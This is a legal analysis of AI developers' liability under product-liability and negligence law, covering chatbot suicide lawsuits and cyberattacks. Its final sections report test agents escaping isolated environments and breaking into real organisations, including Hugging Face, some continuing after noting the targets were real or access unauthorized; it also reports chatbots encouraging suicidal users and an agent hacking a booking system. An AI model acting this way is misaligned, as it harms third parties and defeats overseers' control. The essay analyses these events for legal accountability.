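A product is traditionally a tangible thing, such as a car or a water heater, and courts have long refused to extend the term to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia when they picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

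A chatbot partly resembles both the encyclopedia and the compass. The most important ruling on which comparison fits is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself at 14. He had spent months talking to simulated characters, mainly from *Game of Thrones*, on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service.

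In her *Order* (2025), issued on 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms the company had programmed into the characters. She reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a court had treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff blamed it for distracting a driver.

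The distinction between design and content is easy to apply to an age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says. It is much harder to apply to the model itself, because training determines what the model will say. A complaint that a model talks too readily about suicide, or that it explains how to break into a computer, concerns both its design and its content. *Garcia* gives little guidance on such claims.

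Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. A company that only supplies a sound component is generally not liable for defects in the finished product, but it can be liable if it was substantially involved in building the component into a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied specialised computing power that the app needed to run. A developer that sells access to its model therefore cannot assume that only the app's maker will be liable. The developer would have a better defence than Google if it offered every customer the same model and did not help design their apps.

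OpenAI has also denied that ChatGPT is a product. In court filings, the company calls it a software-based service, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. Users of a model normally all get the same weights, so such defects are rare, though a company might load a corrupted file onto one of its servers. A plaintiff could try to extend the category by arguing that a dangerous answer is a manufacturing defect whenever the developer's published rules for the model forbid it. The developer would reply that every copy of the model occasionally breaks the rules, so these lapses come from its design.

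Most plaintiffs instead allege a design defect and a failure to warn of a danger the company knew or should have known about. To win on a failure to warn, the plaintiff has to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway did not require her to show that she usually heeded warnings. But under Florida law the claim fails if the plaintiff ignored an existing warning or already knew the risk.

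### Testing the design of a system whose answers vary

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits compared with a safer alternative. Florida prefers the consumer-expectations test, while New York prefers the risk-utility test. California accepts either. Once a plaintiff there shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

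*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, rely on the consumer expectations test in their suit against OpenAI. People expect a chatbot to get things wrong, so a single bad answer proves little under this test. They probably do not expect it to encourage a suicidal user, as the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges ChatGPT did in the hours before his death.

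In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors can judge a model's conversation about suicide that way. But if 50 harmless-looking coding requests together produced an attack tool, jurors would need experts to tell them whether a model could have detected that the requests were connected, so the risk-utility test would apply.

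Under the risk-utility test, the jury has to consider all the model's answers, not only the one that hurt the plaintiff. Suppose a chatbot has a billion harmless conversations a day and gives dangerous answers in another 1,000. A filter would stop 900 of the dangerous answers but would also block one harmless conversation in 1,000, or a million a day. That is about 1,100 unnecessary refusals for each dangerous answer stopped, which may be worth it if the answers help people to kill themselves, but not if they contain bad tax advice. The developer could reduce the unnecessary refusals by running the filter only on conversations that mention self-harm.

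### What counts as a safer design

In many states the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a model, the most obvious one is a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the alternative was impractical, although despair is harder to detect than a song lyric.

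Training a model to refuse costs less to run than a separate filter, but users can often talk a model out of refusing, so the plaintiff would have to show that the model would have kept refusing in a long conversation. Because a model's answers vary, experts could rerun the conversation many times with and without the refusal training. If the model gave a dangerous answer in 300 of 1,000 runs without the training and in 10 with it, the jury would have a fairly clear measure of the benefit. The experts would need the exact version of the model that the user had talked to, which the company may have retired.

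**Identity checks** restrict who can get a model's answers without changing the answers. *Garcia* shows that a design claim based on age checks is strong when children's safety is at issue, because a judge can consider it without deciding whether a model's output is speech. Developers could similarly limit hacking tools to verified security researchers. These checks reduce users' privacy and exclude some legitimate users.

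**A later release** fits the test awkwardly, because releasing a model in June instead of March does not by itself change its design. But if the developer would have used those three months to add a safeguard, the alternative design is the model with the safeguard, and the delay is one of its disadvantages. Otherwise, the plaintiff would do better to argue that the company was careless to release the model so soon. Several states similarly allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

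Companies often improve their products after a tragedy. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI described safeguards it hoped to improve, and Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended chat. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, because that could discourage companies from making fixes. The plaintiff can still use it to show that the fix was feasible if the company denies this. California state courts allow plaintiffs to use later fixes to prove a defect in strict-liability cases.

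### Showing that the model caused the harm

The plaintiff must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defect or, in some states, that the defect was a substantial factor in it. The defect need not be the only cause. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years. His parents could reply that a system which recognised the danger that many times should have ended the conversation.

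Evidence in a chatbot case can be unusually good, because the company may have a record of every word. It is harder to show that a safeguard would have prevented the harm. Suppose a filter would have blocked the dangerous answer 90% of the time, and a user who was refused an answer would have had a 50% chance of avoiding harm. The probability that the filter would have prevented the harm is then only 45%, too low to say that it probably would have. Jurors would look at evidence about the particular person instead of multiplying percentages, but they would still have to be persuaded both that the filter would have blocked the answer and that the user would then have avoided harm.

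Other victims may not know that they have a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues observed that a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login is unlikely to tell the victim that a model was involved.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Plaintiffs usually plead negligence alongside strict liability, mainly because a negligence claim survives if the judge decides the chatbot is not a product. Negligence also covers conduct that is hard to describe as a design defect, such as skipping tests or ignoring reports of harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts that saw AI as socially useful were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

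A classic way to define carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss, a company is careless to omit the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a filter costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $3 billion loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $3 billion, or $30 million, which is more than the filter costs, so a developer that omits it is careless. If the filter lowered the chance by only half a percentage point, the expected saving would be $15 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

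The burden includes costs to users as well as to the company. If unnecessary refusals cost users another $15 million, the total burden rises to $35 million, and even the better filter is no longer worth having. The estimate of *P* matters just as much, and for a new model it may be little better than a guess. If expert estimates of the reduction range from 0.2 to 3 percentage points, the expected saving is between $6 million and $90 million, and each side can hire an expert who supports its case.

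The same formula also applies to pacing. If a three-month delay costs $500 million, it must lower the chance of a $3 billion loss by almost 17 percentage points to be worth it. If the potential loss is $300 billion, roughly the scale Amodei fears, a reduction of less than a fifth of a point is enough. Negligence law can therefore, in principle, require a developer to wait, but judges normally ask juries what a reasonably careful company would have done and leave them to weigh the costs.

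A plaintiff does not always have to explain what went wrong inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for a chatbot, since even a carefully built one sometimes gives a bad answer.

### Rulings, settlements and verdicts so far

| Case | Court | Decision so far | Latest status |
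|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Florida | Ruling on a motion to dismiss, May 2025: most claims could proceed | Settled and dismissed, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related cases | State, San Francisco | Order coordinating 12 cases, February 2026 | Before trial; judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Federal, Northern California | Procedural ruling, April 2026: no need to wait for the state cases | Before trial |
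| Florida State University shooting | Federal, Florida | None reported | OpenAI's motion to dismiss, filed by September 2026 |
| Young woman v. Meta and YouTube | State, Los Angeles | Jury verdict for the plaintiff, March 2026 | Decided at trial |
| New Mexico v. Meta | State, New Mexico | Jury verdict for the state, March 2026 | Decided at trial |
| Kentucky school district v. Meta and others | Federal, Northern California | Ruling on a motion, February 2026: claims could go to trial | First trial set for June 2026 |

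*Garcia* was settled before either side had to prove its case. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Her ruling on the app is therefore one trial judge's view of allegations she had to assume were true, and other courts don't have to follow it.

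Judge Ethan Schulman is now in charge of the San Francisco cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). His court appears not to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. A motion in those proceedings covered eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of users aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight also rely on the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence, according to a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Conway had accepted such a claim in *Garcia*, based on a Florida law against exposing children to simulated sexual activity online.

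*Lyons* arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged, killed his mother and himself. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because of parallel litigation in state court. Courthouse News reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe, which lets them avoid some of the difficulties of proving a defect. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In another new case, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents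 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's epilepsy medication and that she died. Their claim is about the content of an answer, so it would test the distinction in *Garcia* much harder than a claim about a missing age check would.

The social-media cases have gone further. In Los Angeles, TikTok and Snap settled in January, just before the first trial. In March, the jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to their platforms and awarded her about $6 million, including punitive damages. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that her lawyers treated the harm as a product-liability problem, not a dispute about content. Formally, though, the verdict was for negligence. The state judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had thrown out the strict-liability claims in 2023 because she did not consider the platforms products.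 Later that year, a federal judge in the same state ruled that some of the platforms' features were similar enough to tangible products for strict liability to apply. Because judges disagree on this, plaintiffs plead both negligence and strict liability.

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer-protection law, and the jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after finding that the company had failed to protect children from online predators. The verdict is encouraging for the attorneys general who are suing OpenAI, but it does little to settle whether an app is a defective product.

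### Free speech and section 230

All the defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. Conway accepted that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the companies had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI tool.

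FIRE, a free-speech group, urged Conway in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let the companies appeal immediately because early decisions about a new medium tend to shape later ones. The case settled before an appeals court ruled on the point. The companies' argument is better than its treatment in *Garcia* suggests. Users read a model's answers as they would read a book, and a developer that trains a model to take one tone or avoid another makes choices rather like an editor's. If a plaintiff argues that the company designed the model to produce the output in question, the company can reply that the design was the company's own expression.

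A model's output may be speech, but the First Amendment does not protect all speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader followed it to murder three people. The publisher conceded for the purposes of a motion that it intended to help criminals, a concession no AI developer is likely to make. In the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow argues that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI, according to Law360.

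Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided, so people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. The protection fits a chatbot poorly because a chatbot writes its own answers. A developer can argue that the model only remixes other people's text, but the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. Section 230 may still help when a chatbot simply reproduces a web page.

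In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements, a court accepted that material made with Meta's AI tools could plausibly be Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, called this conclusion unprecedented. In November 2025, Judge Kuhl refused to grant social-media companies summary judgment under section 230, even though users wrote most of the material on their platforms (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many of the first chatbot cases do not depend on section 230.

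The two defences also conflict. The First Amendment defence is strongest if the developer calls the output its own expression, but the section 230 defence requires it to attribute the same output to somebody else.

### Terms of use, misuse and industry custom

OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade using the service for self-harm. Such terms give a developer limited protection. A minor can usually cancel a contract, as Garcia did on her son's behalf, and a stranger injured by the product never agreed to the terms. In strict liability cases, courts have also long refused to let sellers use contract terms to avoid responsibility for consumers' physical injuries.

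Misuse defeats a claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company's rule against discussing self-harm suggests that it foresaw that misuse. The user's own fault may still reduce the award. If a California jury put the loss at $10 million and the user's share of the blame at 30%, the company would pay $7 million.

A developer could be held liable even if it took the same precautions as everyone else in the industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs had none either. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, held the owners liable because radios were cheap compared with the cargo they could save. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary safety standards can have legal force because courts look at what is reasonable,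 not just what is common.

Industry custom mainly helps the plaintiff. Leaving out a filter is strong evidence of negligence if every other developer runs one, and it may still be negligent if none of them does. This matters in AI, where a race among the few leading companies can make a weak precaution customary within months.

### What a company's own warnings prove

A company is generally liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and AI developers publish a great deal about what could go wrong. Their risk reports describe dangerous abilities found in testing, and their chief executives warn of catastrophe. A plaintiff can normally use a company's own statements against it in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected such warnings to support a finding that serious misuse was foreseeable, though they noted that judges sometimes interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly to reach the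 result they think fair.

In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that Google's employees had raised concerns about people reading too much into a chatbot's words, and that in 2021 Google had refused to release an early model to the public, citing its safety policies. Judge Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that the judge could not consider at that stage what Google had done to correct the problems after 2021. The objection is a good one, because a company is worse off for having looked for problems if an early worry about one model counts as knowledge of a defect in a later one.

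A specific warning is much stronger evidence than a general one. A report that a model helped testers write working attack code in 40% of trials would be strong evidence that the developer could foresee such an attack, but a speech about human extinction would not show that it could foresee a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide. The date of the warning also matters. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week. This disclosure can't show what the company knew when Adam Raine died six months earlier, but the families of people who died after it can use it.

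An injured person can also use reports of past incidents to show that a developer knew its agents might do similar things. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies for an injunction under California's unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of cases in which AI agents had reportedly broken into systems or filed a false police report. That suit is not about product liability, but an injured person could cite the same incidents in a product-liability claim.

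A risk report can also help the developer, since it may show that the company tested for the danger, considered several safeguards and had a sensible reason for choosing one of them. Wide publicity may even defeat a failure-to-warn claim if the user had already heard of the risk. The most damaging document would identify a danger, describe an affordable fix and record a decision to release the model without it. A jury could then apply the Hand formula using the company's own figures, and might add punitive damages if it thought the company had knowingly disregarded people's safety.

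## Cyberattacks enabled or carried out by a model

A cyberattack usually harms someone who never bought or used the model involved. If a criminal carried out the attack with a released model, the developer can blame the criminal. The developer can't make that argument if its own agents broke into another company's computers during a test, but the victim can hardly rely on strict product liability because the developer sold nothing.

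### A criminal with a released model

Suppose a criminal gets a publicly available model to write attack software and uses that software to disable a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer for negligence, arguing that a careful company would have made the model refuse. The hospital must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care.

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably endanger, even those with no contract with it. But tort law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. The hospital will therefore argue that the developer created a danger by releasing the model, and the developer will argue that it only failed to prevent someone else's wrongdoing.

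State courts have drawn this line in different places. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to get there forced a motorist off the road and killed him. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the risk. But in *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app hit a family's car, and the family argued that Apple should have locked the app for drivers. A California appeals court accepted that such accidents were foreseeable, but held that Apple had no duty to prevent them. New York's highest court reached a similar result for handgun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because the makers had so little control over the people who fired the guns.

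A developer that runs a model on its own computers has much more control than a gun maker, because it can see requests, refuse them and close the user's account. This control should help the hospital's case. But a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control and would be in a position closer to Beretta's.

Even if the developer owed a duty, it can argue that the attack was a superseding cause, a later act that ends its responsibility. Courts once treated most deliberate crimes this way. Many now follow a rule in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a crime does not end a defendant's responsibility if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A garage that leaves customers' keys in unlocked cars can't escape liability by blaming the thief, and a developer that carelessly left out protections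 against hacking could not escape it just by blaming the hacker. The rule would not help the hospital if the developer's only mistake was to leave out an age check and the attacker was an adult.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied this reasoning to hackers in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 employees of UPMC, a medical centre, and used it to file false tax returns. The court let the employees sue because UPMC had collected their data and stored it without adequate security, which made a theft foreseeable. But UPMC was holding the victims' own data, and an AI developer has no such connection to the hospital.

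The developer's best factual defence may be that the attacker had alternatives. If a free, downloadable model would have written the same software, a refusal would not have prevented the attack. This defence is weakest for the developer of the most capable model, because for some months no other model can do the same things, but it gets stronger as competitors catch up.

The hospital also has to show that a reasonable safeguard was available, but safeguards against hacking can hurt defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when staff asked leading commercial models to analyse records of the July attack on the company, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A jury weighing a stricter filter would have to count such delays against it. Special access for verified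 security teams would reduce the delays, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

No American court appears to have ruled on a claim like the hospital's. The nearest cases concern violence by ChatGPT users, such as the Florida State University shooting. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A ruling on whether OpenAI had to act on what it saw would also matter for hacking, since a developer may see an attack being prepared.

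Sometimes a released model breaks into a computer even though its user intended no crime. Axios described an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Here the model's developer could not argue that a crime by the user ended the developer's responsibility. It could still argue that the company that built the agent, or the user who gave the agent access, should share the blame.

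### Gun makers, platforms and CrowdStrike

Developers will probably cite two recent Supreme Court decisions in favour of companies whose products criminals had used. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico had sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A 2005 statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, except when a maker knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some dealers will break the law is different from joining in their crimes.

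In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to an act of terrorism. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms, but treated those supporters like any other users. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack.

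Neither decision prevents the hospital from suing for negligence. Congress has not given AI developers the special protection it gave gun makers, and someone can be careless without knowingly helping a criminal. The decisions matter more if the hospital accuses the developer of aiding the attacker, because it would then have to prove what the developer knew. A developer that never noticed the attacker would almost certainly defeat that claim, but one whose staff had identified his account, understood the plan and kept serving him might lose.

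*Delta v. CrowdStrike* seems more helpful to the hospital because it involves damage to computers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

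CrowdStrike's own software did the damage, however, and no criminal was involved. Delta was also a customer, and its contract limited CrowdStrike's liability. Delta hopes to avoid that limit by proving gross negligence. The hospital has no contract with the AI developer, so no such limit applies, but it also can't claim that the developer promised it anything. Delta's case is closer to one in which a developer's own agents damage a customer's systems.

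### Lost money and corrupted data

Even if the hospital proved that the developer was careless, it might recover very little. Under the economic loss rule, a stranger generally cannot sue in negligence for lost money unless the defendant also injured a person or damaged the stranger's property. Courts adopted the rule mainly because financial losses can spread almost without limit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence. The rule would probably also stop a hospital's caterers and laundry from suing over money they lose when the hospital's computers fail.

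The hospital's own claim may depend on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, because an attack often scrambles data without harming the machines that store it. A ruined scanner would clearly count. Most decisions on this question interpret the wording of insurance policies. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut had wiped programming from a company's computers, and a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of their use as physical damage. Ohio's Supreme Court decided the opposite in *EMOI v. Owners Insurance* (2022), after an attacker had encrypted a medical billing company's files. It reasoned that software has no physical existence.

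Some tort decisions do protect data. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that electronic records could support a claim for taking someone's property. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court allowed a claim for purely financial losses where the duty of care did not come from a contract, which offers another way around the rule, though other states apply it more strictly. The European Union's new product-liability rules treat the destruction or corruption of data as damage, but not if the data is used for professional purposes, so they would not help a hospital either.

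If the data counts as property, the hospital can usually also claim the income it lost because of the damage. It would have a weaker claim to income lost because it switched off undamaged systems as a precaution or because patients stayed away out of fear. If a court decides that nothing was damaged, the hospital might recover nothing in negligence. The rule would not affect a patient who was injured because doctors could not open a medical record, since that is a physical injury.

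### How the loss is divided

Suppose the attack costs the hospital $10 million in damaged systems and $30 million in lost revenue, minus any expenses the hospital saved. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the developer and 15% to the hospital, which had failed for months to install a security update. The police never find the attacker. How much the developer owes then depends on who has to cover the attacker's share.

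| Who bears the attacker's 60% | Developer owes if only the damaged systems count | Developer owes if lost revenue also counts |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| The hospital and the developer, in proportion to their own fault | $6.25 million | $25 million |
| The developer | $8.5 million | $34 million |

If each party pays only its own share, the developer pays 25% of the loss. If the developer must also cover the attacker's share, it pays 85%, and the hospital bears only its own 15%. Some states divide a share that nobody can collect among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The developer was responsible for 25 of the remaining 40 points of fault, so it would pay 62.5% of the loss. Depending on the rule and the treatment of revenue, the same developer, taking the same care, could owe anywhere from $2.5 million to $34 million.

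California generally makes a defendant responsible for all of a victim's financial loss except the victim's own share, so the developer would probably owe $8.5 million or $34 million there. In Texas, a defendant usually pays only its own share unless its fault is more than half, so the developer would owe $2.5 million or $10 million. The Restatement recommends that someone who failed to protect a victim from a particular crime also cover the criminal's share. Juries would naturally put most of the blame on the criminal, so without this rule the duty to guard against crime would be worth little to the victim.

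Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally bar a negligence claim by anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the harm. In those states, the hospital would get nothing if it were found 15% at fault for leaving its system unpatched. Whether a delay of months was careless would depend on how dangerous the flaw was and whether the hospital could safely interrupt its equipment to fix it. If models help criminals exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered, a delay that was once normal may start to look careless.

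### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. For these tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and attacked real companies, mainly Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and later said the main model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, also took part, with fewer safeguards than the public version. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's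 research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

The known harm was fairly small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that the intruder, which it had not yet identified, had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists.

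METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour independently. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for answers to their test. The attack did not improve their scores. Many of the test's problems may have had no known solution, and the agents rarely gave up. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, but continued.

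OpenAI acknowledged that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team began responding to a related problem, but the leaders of that response did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Even on OpenAI's account, that was four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion.

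### Break-ins during other tests

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

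In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It identified the company as real but continued the attack. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before an automatic security check removed it. An unreleased research model caused the third incident but stopped after identifying its target as real. The two organisations Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything.

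The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute said that it had switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking, a common practice in such tests, and that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had confirmed violations of its terms of service.

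Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models were given false information about their surroundings. That distinction matters for preventing the next incident, but it would not help much in court, because a company can be negligent in setting up a test whatever the model was trying to do. Anthropic's mistake may be easier to prove than OpenAI's, because someone could have checked for the open connection Anthropic's models used, whereas OpenAI's models had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic itself wrote that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

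Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, said that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they did not establish an industry pattern. A developer whose agents escape after these disclosures will find it hard to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

### Who has sued or investigated

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also praised OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face appears not to have sued, and no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or its staff.

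Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing. LASST is seeking an injunction and legal fees, but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

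LASST was not hacked, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so LASST may well meet this requirement.

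The suit also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps LASST less than it might seem, because LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the computer-crime law requires. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported that LASST's complaint argues OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The warning signs in May partly support that argument, but OpenAI could have known that its agents had reached the internet without knowing that they were breaking into Hugging Face.

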